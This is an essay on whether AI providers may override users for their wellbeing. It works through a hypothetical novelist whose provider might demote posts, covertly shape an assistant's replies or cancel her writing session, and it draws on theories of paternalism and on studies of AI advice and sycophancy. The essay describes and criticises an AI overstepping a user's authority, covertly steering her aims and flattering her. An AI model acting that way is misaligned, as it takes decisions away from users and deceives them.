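Erickson considers the objection that such an assistant would be overbearing. If a user asks which vape is best, for example, an assistant that must serve her interests might seem bound to refuse, because vaping is probably bad for her. Erickson thinks it could still act as a responsible adviser, providing the information and warning of the risks, and refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal ones. Erickson suggests deciding which harms an assistant ought to prevent by considering how severe and likely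 they are, whether they are acute or chronic, and whether they affect anyone besides the user.

By these criteria, the provider should advise Amira about her sleep and leave the decision to her, since the harm builds up slowly and falls mostly on her. But the criteria only grade harms, so they might support cancelling a session if her sleep got much worse, while on Kant's account she would still have the right to decide what is on her calendar.

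A duty of loyalty alone does not rule out the cancellation either, because a provider that cancels the session purely for Amira's sake gains nothing from it and has no conflict of interest to disclose. The duty must also include a rule about who decides what her interests are. Lawyers work under such a rule. A lawyer owes her client loyalty, but the client decides whether to accept a settlement.

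Ripstein's account of fiduciaries suggests how to frame the provider's duty. He groups fiduciaries with parents, because both deal with someone who cannot consent, or whose dependence makes her consent doubtful. They may act only for that person's benefit. Extending this duty to cover competent adults is risky, because a provider might start to think of its users as wards. But Ripstein presents the duty as a restriction on the fiduciary, who may not use the other person or her assets for ends she does not share. A similar duty would limit what the provider may do with Amira's manuscript and calendar, but would not let it decide when she goes to bed.

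Fiduciaries who breach their duty can face heavy financial penalties, so a provider under such a duty could no longer interfere with impunity, although Amira would still have to find out that it had interfered.

### Rules made in public

A court also needs to know what belongs to whom. Hijaz and Klein (2025) argue in *The online state of nature* that large platforms have created pockets of what Kant calls the state of nature, where people have rights but no common authority to settle the limits of those rights. If Amira and her provider disagreed in good faith about who controls a hosted calendar, the provider's view would prevail because it runs the servers. Kant holds that people ought to leave such a condition even if nobody in it behaves badly.

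Self-regulation does not solve this. Hijaz and Klein discuss the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. An industry code would have a similar weakness, because on Hijaz and Klein's Kantian view rules must come from a will that includes everyone, and several powerful companies can agree on terms that suit only themselves. The phrase "state of nature" somewhat overstates the problem, since contract, consumer and data-protection law already apply to platforms.

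Hijaz and Klein use marriage to show how far public law may go. The state may set conditions for a valid marriage, such as a minimum age, but it may not tell people whom to marry. Similarly, a law could require providers to describe a wellbeing mode clearly, offer it as a choice and let users leave it, without defining wellbeing for them.

A broader Kantian argument supports regulating the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it to advertisers. If the state may act against hindrances to freedom, it may restrict products that damage people's capacity to set and pursue purposes. It may not restrict a product merely because people would be happier without it. The argument therefore requires evidence that a product damages this capacity, not just that people use it more than they would like. It works best for children, whose capacities are still developing.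 It can also support limits on employers who expect staff to answer messages at night, an issue that French law requires firms with at least 50 employees to negotiate.

The argument gives far less support to a law keeping adults off social media at night. In 2023 Utah passed a law to keep children off social media between 10:30 pm and 6:30 am. If a state applied the same rule to Amira, it would be making the decision she objects to her provider making.

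The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, already imposes some duties on platforms that use recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain in plain language the main parameters that determine what users see, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways to order content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour).

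If Amira's provider were that large, she could choose the option without profiling, which would stop any late-night ranking based on her records. If predicted wellbeing were among the main criteria, the provider would have to say so in its terms. But it would not have to tell her that it had moved a particular post or expected that post to be bad for her. Neither article requires the provider to ask her before switching on welfare-based ranking. She can refuse to let it predict what is good for her, but she cannot require it to help her finish the novel instead. Both articles also fit feeds better than conversations, and it is unclear how far they apply to an assistant's replies.

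Hamilton doubts that national laws can do enough, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond. The EU's size helps with the first problem, but its procedures are slow. The European Commission has been preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, and in 2025 it consulted the public on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The Act cannot bind any provider until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

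The practices the Commission asked about include personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities for commercial gain. A rule against this would matter even for a provider that measures wellbeing with good intentions, because it could also use its estimate of when Amira is too tired to write well to identify when she is easiest to sell to.

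## When care for a user becomes paternalism

If Amira found out what the provider had been doing about her sleep, she would probably complain that it was treating her like a child. This differs from the complaint about her rights. On Kant's account, the provider wrongs her by cancelling her writing session whatever its motive, but someone who calls the cancellation paternalistic objects partly to the motive.

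### Three definitions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. He suggests that a person acts paternalistically towards someone if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, does so without his consent, and does so only because she believes it will be good for him. Lying to him counts as interference, and so does withholding information he has a right to. *Internal and External Paternalism* reads the first condition broadly, to include interference with how someone makes a decision.

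According to Seana Shiffrin's definition, quoted in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018), A acts paternalistically towards B when A substitutes her own judgement or agency for B's, about B's interests or matters that are properly B's to control, because A thinks her own judgement is likely to be better. This does not require any loss of liberty. If you refuse to help a friend put up shelves because you think he ought to learn carpentry and don't trust him to learn it otherwise, you treat him paternalistically without restricting him. Nor does a paternalist need to be thinking of the other person's good. In another of Shiffrin's examples, someone at a conference interrupts a questioner because he believes he can put the point more eloquently. By this standard, a provider would act paternalistically if its assistant quietly replaced one of Amira's sentences with a better one.

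Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes Jonathan Quong's two conditions for paternalism. A must be trying to improve B's welfare, interests or values in a decision that B faces, and A must be motivated partly by a negative judgement about B's ability to handle that decision well, even with the relevant information. The supposed failing may be in B's reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions.

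Suppose the provider acts only for Amira's good, doubts that she can manage her own sleep, and has no authorisation for any of its four acts. The definitions then give these verdicts:

| Act | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank posts about writing lower after 11 pm | Doubtful, as she loses no option | Yes | Yes |
| Tell her openly what it predicts | No | Usually not | Usually not |
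| Quietly shape the assistant's replies | Yes, if this interferes with her decision | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel the writing session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Telling her is the least troubling act on all three definitions. Shiffrin thinks reasoned persuasion respects a person's agency, and for Quong, giving someone a fact she lacks through no fault of her own doesn't imply a low opinion of her. But George Tsai, whom Begon discusses, argues that giving someone even good reasons can be paternalistic if she hasn't yet had a chance to think for herself. If the assistant began every late session by giving Amira reasons to go to bed, she could fairly say that the provider didn't trust her to think of them.

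If the provider cancelled the session to keep Amira scrolling, none of the definitions would count this as paternalism, although it would violate her independence just as much. Mixed motives are a harder case. If the provider also expects well-rested users to keep their subscriptions, it no longer acts *only* for her good, so its action is not paternalism on a strict reading of Dworkin's definition.

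A company can treat its users as poor judges of their own evenings without anyone there having put it that way. The staff who chose the weight on welfare in the ranking formula have never heard of Amira, but the formula can still reflect a low opinion of her. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares paternalism with cruelty. We explain cruelty by describing someone who knowingly causes pain, but people can also be cruel through ignorance or by accident.

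Begon reports a more serious doubt about definitions based on motive, which is that everyone reasons badly sometimes, so a low opinion of someone's judgement may be accurate and need not be insulting. One answer is that the wrong lies in acting on the distrust, not in the distrust itself. A person's autonomy may give others an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however good those are. The provider may then correctly believe that Amira is bad at going to bed and still not be entitled to cancel anything for that reason.

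Cholbi thinks paternalism is a strong objection to an act, though a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh it. The strength of the objection depends on which part of a person's agency the paternalist takes over. A friend who wants you to be more frugal might insist that you give her no birthday present, or might disable the pop-up adverts on your computer that feed your compulsive spending. Both aim at the same good, but disabling the adverts is much more intrusive. For the same reason, it is generally worse to override someone's ends than to correct how she pursues them. By this measure, shaping the replies is the worst of the four acts, because it is meant to change what Amira is trying to do. Cancelling the session obstructs one evening's work but leaves her purpose unchanged. Kant's account of rights counted most firmly against the cancellation, so the two theories explain different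 problems with the provider's conduct.

### Kant on governments and helpers

Kant's best-known attack on paternalism is in his 1793 essay "Theory and Practice", where he says that nobody can force their own idea of happiness on someone else (8:290). He imagines a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for small children, who cannot yet tell what is good for them and must wait for him to decide. He calls this the greatest despotism imaginable, even if the ruler is benevolent.

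Unlike a government, Amira's provider can't fine her, and she can leave. The passage therefore applies directly to a state that ordered every platform to rank by an official measure of happiness, but only by analogy to a company that chooses to rank this way.

The *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, deals with what individuals owe one another, so it fits the provider better. Kant thinks we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, and that they decide what their happiness includes (6:388). In his view, except with young children and the insane, we can benefit people only according to their own idea of happiness, so forcing a gift on someone does them no good (6:454). He also asks whether a landowner who has taken away a serf's freedom can count as the serf's benefactor for looking after him, and plainly doubts it.

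At 6:388, however, he adds that I may refuse people many things that they think will make them happy but I do not, unless they have a right to them. Together, the two passages suggest that a provider that wants to do Amira good has to start from her idea of a good life, in which the novel is central. The provider may decline to help with parts of that life, unless it has promised to help with them.

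*Declining to help* differs from *steering*. Someone who declines withholds their own help and leaves the other person free to get it elsewhere, while someone who steers tries to bring about a particular outcome in that person's life. Suppose that at half past midnight the assistant tells Amira it will not plan the next chapter with her tonight, and she takes the chapter to another company's assistant. If the provider was only declining, it has nothing more to do. If it was steering, its plan has failed, and it will be tempted to try something else, such as making the chapter sound less promising the next evening.

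Software that declines to help also has to make that clear. As with a broken promise, Amira can look for help elsewhere only if she knows she hasn't received it.

Refusing to help someone can also be a way of steering them. Quong imagines refusing to lend a friend £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. In a similar example from Groll, Fatima is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors, so her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her getting to another. In a second version, she could get there only in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys because he knows she would take the car anyway. Rob violates her property rights only in the first version, but many people find him paternalistic in both.

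Groll argues that Rob wrongs her both times, because competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Others need authorisation, although they can usually assume they have it for presents, surprise parties and gifts to charity. If this is correct, the provider would wrong Amira by hiding posts for the sake of her sleep, even if it owned the feed entirely.

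Oddly, this right would let Rob keep his keys to save petrol but not out of worry about Fatima's hearing, so whether he wronged her would depend on his motive. Kant's permission to refuse avoids this problem and seems the better account of what Rob owes her. Groll's account better explains why Fatima, if she learned his reasons, would resent a refusal out of worry more than one to save petrol. She can have good reason to resent it even if she had no claim to the car.

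### Whose algorithm is it?

Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, thinks it would be absurd for companies to conclude from this that they should stop caring about their users' wellbeing. She imagines a company whose ethics committee is considering a change to its ranking that would leave users better informed. If paternalism depends on the motive, the committee's simplest advice for avoiding it is to make the same change for selfish reasons, and Donohue concludes that we are worrying about the wrong thing.

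She argues that paternalism troubles us because someone has made a decision that belonged to somebody else. A mother who makes her son wear a coat in freezing weather does nothing odd, but if she also insists on the colour, she has taken over a choice that should be his. She cares about him in both cases. It is therefore not wrong to want someone to do well, and a company may treat its users' wellbeing as a direct reason to act, as long as it stays within its own *sphere of legitimate agency*.

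A provider could defend welfare-based personalisation of its feed by arguing that the ranking algorithm is its own, so it may adjust the algorithm for users' good, just as a café owner may stop selling cigarettes. Donohue rejects the premise that the algorithm is the provider's own. She thinks the order of Facebook's feed belongs partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society, because of the platform's size and influence, the lack of alternatives for some of what it offers, and its users' contribution to its success. She offers these reasons as tentative support, not as a full argument. She also doubts that users have a strict right to opt out of changes, partly because no earlier ordering has a special claim to be the default. Regulators or elected officials may be better placed to decide.

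Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, reach a different conclusion about a real case, Facebook's Click-Gap. Introduced in April 2019, Click-Gap lowers the ranking of posts that link to websites that get far more of their traffic from Facebook than from the rest of the internet. A large gap suggests that a site does well in the feed but has little following elsewhere, as is often true of fake news sites. Rubel and colleagues call Click-Gap *epistemic paternalism*. A person acts this way when she does something just because she judges that it might leave someone else better informed, regardless of what she thinks they want.

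On this account, paternalism does not require interference. Suppose Molly worries that her friend Ray has no smoke alarm. She thinks he would agree that he needs one but never get round to buying it, and that he would refuse if she offered to buy it for him. So she buys one without asking, expecting him to install it once he has it. She has spent her own money and left him free to do as he likes, but her gift still seems paternalistic. A provider therefore can't escape the charge of paternalism just because it owns the algorithm, since people can be paternalistic with things that belong to them.

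Donohue replies that the definition is too broad. It would count a driver as a paternalist if he stopped at a red light only to avoid hurting a pedestrian and didn't care whether the pedestrian would rather he drove on. She adds that Meta probably had other motives for Click-Gap, so Click-Gap may not fit the definition.

Rubel and colleagues do not think Click-Gap was wrong. They judge such policies by whether everyone affected could reasonably endorse them. Users could still post and follow what they liked, and people typically want their beliefs to be accurate, so the change helped them form views they would accept on reflection. The need was also serious, because fake news encourages people to refuse vaccines. After Facebook banned fake news from advertisements in 2016, the amount that users shared fell by about 75%.

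This justification extends only partly to Amira's feed. Click-Gap serves an aim that nearly all users share, but they differ over how much sleep a book is worth. It also protects other people from disease, whereas Amira's short nights mainly harm her. Users could reasonably endorse or reject late-night demotion, which is a reason to offer it as a setting. Shaping the replies would more clearly fail Rubel and colleagues' test, because a novelist is unlikely, on reflection, to endorse a loss of interest that someone else engineered.

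Donohue's approach has its own difficulty, because the tool may lie within the provider's sphere while its target, Amira's bedtime, lies within hers. Begon makes a similar point about the lender, who owns the £50 but is trying to use it to influence what his friend does with his own body. If we judge by the tool, the provider may steer people as much as it likes through anything it owns. We could judge by the target instead, but then the provider's aims matter again, and Donohue had hoped to do without them.

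She is surely right, though, that a provider can act out of concern for its users. If its notifications wake people at 2 am, it can stop sending them for that reason. This takes no decision away from anyone, because the provider is ending a disturbance it caused, and anyone who wants the notifications can ask for them back.

### Children, crises and impaired judgement

All of this assumes that the user is a competent adult who knows what she is doing. John Stuart Mill described a man about to step onto a ruined bridge. If there is no time to warn him, or he doesn't understand our language, we may hold him back until we learn whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. *Soft paternalism* permits this interference to protect people from choices that are not really voluntary, or to find out whether their choices are voluntary. *Hard paternalism* sometimes permits us to stop him even if he knows the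 bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross.

Joel Feinberg, who developed the soft view, counted a choice as less than voluntary if the person was coerced, lacked relevant facts, was in a disturbed emotional state, reasoned mistakenly or had not considered the matter carefully. Few choices are completely free of these problems, so voluntariness comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how much is enough.

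Amira is tired at 1 am but not confused, and she scheduled the session days earlier, during the day. The soft paternalist may ask her once whether she still wants to go on. If she says yes, he has to let her write, because his only justification for interfering was doubt about whether she meant it.

Software that looks for impaired judgement will often be wrong about individuals. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 people online at 1 am are too exhausted or distressed to decide sensibly, and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of both the impaired and the unimpaired. It will flag 180 impaired users and 980 others, so about 84% of the people it flags are not impaired. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever impairment is rare. The errors hardly matter if the software responds with a question that takes a second to answer, but if it locks people out, most of them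 will be competent adults.

Some critics say soft paternalism allows too much interference, and others say it allows too little. Begon describes how people can use doubts about competence as a pretext for overriding groups or choices that they already mistrust. A provider that estimates that the novel is bad for Amira could easily start to treat her wish to continue as a symptom of impairment. Evidence of impairment therefore has to come from something other than her disagreement with the estimate, such as incoherent messages or a sudden reversal of a settled plan. Other critics object that the soft paternalist must let people do terrible harm to themselves if they choose it voluntarily enough.

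Children are the least controversial exception. Groll imagines Fatima at ten years old, with a father who forbids the concert to protect her hearing. Shiffrin would not call this paternalism, because she reserves the word for treating competent adults like children. Others call it soft paternalism and see nothing wrong with it. But the father's authority does not pass to other adults who have views about the child, or to a company whose software she uses. A provider can carry out a parent's decision to close the feed at nine, or obey a law that protects minors. Parents' authority also has limits, as Donohue's coat example shows, and it shrinks as the child gets older. If a sixteen-year-old is writing a novel, her parents may reasonably insist that she sleeps on school nights, but it would be strange for them to decide whether she should care about writing. It would be stranger for a provider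 to decide this by shaping what an assistant tells her, particularly since her interests are still forming.

In an acute crisis, a provider may do more for adults too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one justification: because people know they are liable to depression, they would all agree to short-term interventions to prevent suicide while someone finds out what is wrong and tries to treat it. If Amira told the assistant she was in immediate danger of killing herself, it could refuse to give any information that would help her do so, put her in touch with a crisis line and encourage her to contact somebody nearby. Hard and soft paternalists disagree about whether to stop someone who has calmly decided to die, but a provider could hardly establish from a conversation that such a decision was voluntary, so both views support protecting her.

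The permission lasts only as long as the danger or the doubt. The provider may not spend the following months weakening her interest in the novel, even if it believes that writing makes her unhappy.

Most impaired judgement is less dramatic. After two nights without sleep, Amira might tell the agent to email her publisher and withdraw the book. She may be unable to take the email back, so the agent could reasonably ask her to confirm it, and perhaps suggest waiting until morning. If she confirms and seems to understand what she is doing, the provider has no reason under soft paternalism to hold the email any longer.

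### Autonomy as one part of wellbeing

A welfarist may think the dispute rests on a mistake. If people need to run their own lives to flourish, a good estimate of their welfare will already include this, and a provider that aims at wellbeing will leave them alone whenever interfering would do more harm than good.

Self-determination theory, the source of the autonomy scale proposed for recommenders, gives the reply some scientific support. *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, by Calvo, Peters and colleagues, describes the theory's three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Studies in workplaces, classrooms, clinics and sport have found that people who feel more autonomous persist longer at what they do, perform better and have greater psychological wellbeing. Autonomy here means acting willingly, so a person can depend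 on someone else and still be autonomous. Under this definition, Amira would be autonomous if she gladly left her bedtime to the provider.

The theory can also give grounds for criticising well-meant software. Calvo and colleagues cite an eight-week study of wearable fitness trackers in which users' autonomous motivation fell. In focus groups, people described short bursts of motivation from competition, guilt and internal pressure. A provider that measured only steps might have missed the fall in autonomous motivation.

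But the theory's scales don't capture influences that people haven't noticed. Calvo and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know how YouTube's recommendations are narrowing her view of the world is likely to feel highly autonomous while watching. Their working definition of autonomy in technology therefore includes the absence of deception, as well as willingness and freedom from pressure.

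Even a perfect measure would leave the problem that arose with independence, that any component of a sum can be traded for the others. Suppose the provider defines her welfare as

W = S + αA

where S is the predicted change in her sleep and mood, A is the predicted change in her autonomy, and α is the weight on autonomy. Cancelling tonight's session might give S = +0.40 and A = −0.10. With α = 1, W is +0.30 and the provider cancels. With α = 5, W is −0.10 and the session stays. But after a week of bad nights S might rise to +0.60, and W would then be +0.10. A higher weight means that the provider needs a larger benefit before it overrides her, but some benefit will always be large enough.

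To set a limit, the provider removes unauthorised cancellation from the available actions before the software compares scores, so no value of S can make the software choose it.

The welfarist could give autonomy absolute priority, so that no amount of sleep outweighs any loss of it. This still would not be a limit, because a provider could trade autonomy now for autonomy later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people justify paternalism this way, for example to keep someone from taking drugs that would destroy her mind. By the same reasoning, the provider could cancel tonight's session to prevent a collapse that would leave Amira unable to run her life for a month. Under a limit, the provider could not override her even to reduce the total overriding in her life.

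Limits can leave users worse off. If the collapse is real and cancelling one session would prevent it, a provider that keeps to the limit lets it happen. Cholbi says it would be remarkable if an act were impermissible simply because it was paternalistic, even when its benefits would be enormous. A defender of limits can answer that the provider may still warn her, as often and as bluntly as is decent, and that the limit can include exceptions for emergencies. These exceptions have to depend on conditions set in advance, such as immediate danger to life, because an exception that applied whenever W was high enough would turn the limit back into a component of the sum.

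Some welfarists would accept a limit on paternalism for the sake of welfare itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how someone who judges rules by their consequences might reason. If paternalists usually do more harm than good, and nobody can reliably identify the exceptions beforehand, the best rule is to allow no paternalism at all. This is a good argument for binding providers whose welfare estimates are as weak as today's. It would no longer hold if software learned to identify the exceptions, but the Kantian objection to cancelling Amira's session would still apply.

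## Whether software knows better than the user

A provider could accept every criticism of today's welfare estimates and reply that next year's will be better. If software came to know better than Amira what makes her life go well, she would lose one of the oldest arguments for letting her decide.

### The argument from knowledge

John Stuart Mill makes this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He says that a person cares more about her own wellbeing than anyone else does, and knows far more about it. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of her. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the related argument against central planning that an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people. Amira knows that her ninth chapter is going well and that she slept badly on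 Tuesday because a neighbour had a party, while an expert on sleep knows neither.

Her provider may know both, along with things she has forgotten or would rather not admit, such as how often she deletes in the morning what she wrote after 1 am. In *Liberal AI* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses that Mill and Hayek based their case for freedom of choice partly on what choosers know. He argues that AI can now supply missing information and help people overcome their biases while leaving the choice with them. He still wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, because they care about different things.

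### Choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein introduced a tool he calls a *choice engine*, and he developed the idea in *Brave new world?* (2025). A person gives the engine some information about herself and what she wants, and it recommends one or more options. If she asks for a laptop that costs less than $1,200 and weighs under three pounds, it lists some.

Sunstein begins by criticising measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels are supposed to help people who struggle to control what they eat, but they seem to have more effect on people who don't. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A measure like this can improve the average diet and still leave people worse off overall, if those who already ate well change their habits and the rest just feel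 ashamed. A choice engine could offer help only to the people it would benefit.

Much of that help would concern *internalities*, the costs people impose on their future selves. In a study Sunstein cites, Gillingham and colleagues examined car sales after misstated fuel-economy figures were corrected. They found that buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents on the price. American cars already carry a label that compares fuel costs over five years, so information alone may not be enough. A choice engine could ask a buyer what she needs, rank the suitable cars as good, better and best, and point out that one costs $800 more but saves $8,000 over ten years. She could still buy any car she liked.

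Choice engines can be more or less forceful. In Sunstein's example of retirement savings, a mild one shows an employee a menu of suitable plans. A moderately paternalistic one shows an "are you sure?" prompt or requires extra clicks before she can pick a plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one blocks her from picking it.

The mild versions are hard to object to. Someone who wants a cheap car but buys an expensive one because the arithmetic is tedious gains nothing from being left to make that mistake. She has also asked for advice and said what she wants. Demoting posts about writing after 11 pm leaves all of Amira's options open, as Sunstein requires, but Amira has neither asked for advice nor said what she wants.

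*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team ran in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants were given four scenarios, each designed to produce a well-known bias. Some had no AI, some could click for its advice, some saw the advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI helped people avoid bias, but how much depended on the bias and on how the researchers presented the advice. Sunstein himself warns that choice engines may have biases of their own, and that companies may use them to exploit people's biases.

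### Methods and purposes

One of the four biases was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. Software that looks for this bias could easily find it in Amira's decision to keep working on a novel after two years. That diagnosis would be wrong if she still wanted to write the book and weren't continuing only because of the time she had spent.

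Discussions of paternalism often distinguish correcting someone's means from correcting her ends. "Means" here are the methods she uses, not, as in Kant, what she is entitled to use. If Amira wants to finish her novel by March, a choice engine might show her that she cuts most of what she writes after 1 am, and that she would finish sooner by writing for an hour before breakfast. She can check this correction to her method against her drafts. If the engine instead displayed a message that no novel is worth so many tired mornings, the message would reject her purpose without identifying any error in how she pursues it.

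Internalities blur this distinction, because saying that someone neglects her future requires a view on how much the future should count. Sunstein acknowledges this. He assumes that rational people should add up their wellbeing over a whole life, with a reasonable discount for delay, and notes that someone who thought of her later self as a different person might disagree. Most people will accept his assumption, at least for cars, where the cost and the saving are both in dollars.

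The concept of an internality doesn't help much with Amira. Her short nights hurt her the next day, but finishing the novel would benefit her next year, so someone worried about neglect of the future could take either side. Sunstein, who mostly treats impatience as a problem, even remarks that it can give people the push they need to complete a project. To know whether her late nights are an internality overall, the provider has to weigh the book against the mornings, and it and Amira disagree about how to do that.

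### What people gain by choosing

Brendan McCord, replying to Sunstein in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, thinks the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Mill also held that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. A buyer who accepts the engine's recommendation may get a better car, but she hasn't had to weigh the trade-offs or ask herself what she wants. If she did the same with every large decision for ten years, she would still be free to overrule the engine but might lose the judgement to do it well.

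McCord reads Hayek in a similar way. Much of the knowledge Hayek cared about doesn't exist until people produce it by trying things and living with the results. Amira may not yet know whether she wants to be a novelist if it means losing sleep, and a year of writing at night is one way to find out. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, finds the same tension between Sunstein's behavioural economics and his support for what Mill called experiments of living.

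McCord also asks who defines the ideal chooser. Choice engines are meant to steer people towards what they would choose if they had adequate information and no biases, so someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and in practice that will be whoever builds the engine. A user who follows its recommendations may feel she is getting closer to what she really wants when she is only moving towards the designer's idea of a rational person.

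This objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Recognising that a buyer has miscalculated her fuel costs requires no theory of the ideal chooser. If the argument about lost judgement covers every kind of help, it also counts against relying on doctors, guidebooks and well-informed friends, as people always have. A choice engine that saves Amira a weekend of comparing cars also gives her time to exercise her judgement on chapter ten.

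McCord cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice exercises but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. This supports the unsurprising view that people learn less from exercises when a tool does the work for them. It doesn't show that people who take advice forget how to decide what matters to them, which is McCord's greatest worry.

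### Advice that people follow

McCord and Sunstein both assume that software can make people better off if they follow its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

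By then 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. But when the researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score, they found no lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so the difference may well have been zero.

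At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who ignored it. This is weak evidence that the advice helped, because the hobby group showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.17. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something in their lives both act on suggestions and start to feel better.

The trial's limits favour neither side. It tested a single conversation with a model from 2024 and relied on people's own reports of what they had done. It showed that advice about personal problems did no more good than a chat about hobbies, though even the hobby chats contained some advice. Because everyone talked to an AI, the trial could not show how either compares with no conversation at all.

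### What people like and what does them good

Repeated use could have effects that one conversation doesn't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each person a version, with or without memory of earlier sessions, and either emotional or political topics.

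In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. People with the relationship-seeking versions also reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of their conversations, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. These versions had no measurable benefit for emotional health, where the effect was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), or for social health, where the effect was 0.04 and could easily be chance.

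The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. Relative to that group, people who discussed politics for a month improved and people who discussed emotional matters did not change, which suggests that the latter missed a benefit more than they were harmed. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

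Fréget, Reshef and Senik compared people who talked to AI with people who carried on as normal, which neither of the other trials did. In a large sample of French adults, they asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days.

The people who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. This fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT users who gave up AI became less lonely. But researchers had asked the participants to talk to AI every day, and people who talk to it only when they want to may fare differently.

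People can also like a reply because it tells them they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic model were 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right, on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

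Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, they rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. The "dependence" in the title refers to this trust and willingness to return, which the researchers measured straight after the conversation. The researchers did not follow participants up or measure their wellbeing. Still, a provider that estimated Amira's welfare from her ratings of the assistant would be using the kind of evidence that both groups of researchers found misleading.

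Anderson and colleagues cite the findings on advice and sycophancy to support the opt-in wellbeing mode they propose. Users would choose whether it acted as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule it. None of these experiments tested a different training target, though it is reasonable to hope that one would produce better results.

### Knowing more about the user

Sunstein's hopes depend on personalisation, but people who received personalised advice in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues ended up no better off than the hobby group. Their model had their demographic details and their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people whose model had no such information, and their wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. In the month-long trial, giving the chatbot a memory had no effect on emotional or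 social health.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, compared two kinds of personalisation. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes getting advice about relationships from a model. One group used a model that remembered their earlier conversations, another used one with a profile drawn from a long survey, and a third used one with no personal information. People felt closer to the model with each session, to the same degree in all three groups. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice, by roughly 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, perhaps because it felt presumptuous from a model they had just started using.

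By the end, people whose model either had a memory or had no personal information had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose model used the survey did not show this drop. The study lasted only five days and was about closeness, reliance, disclosure and regret, so it can't show whether personalisation made anyone's life better.

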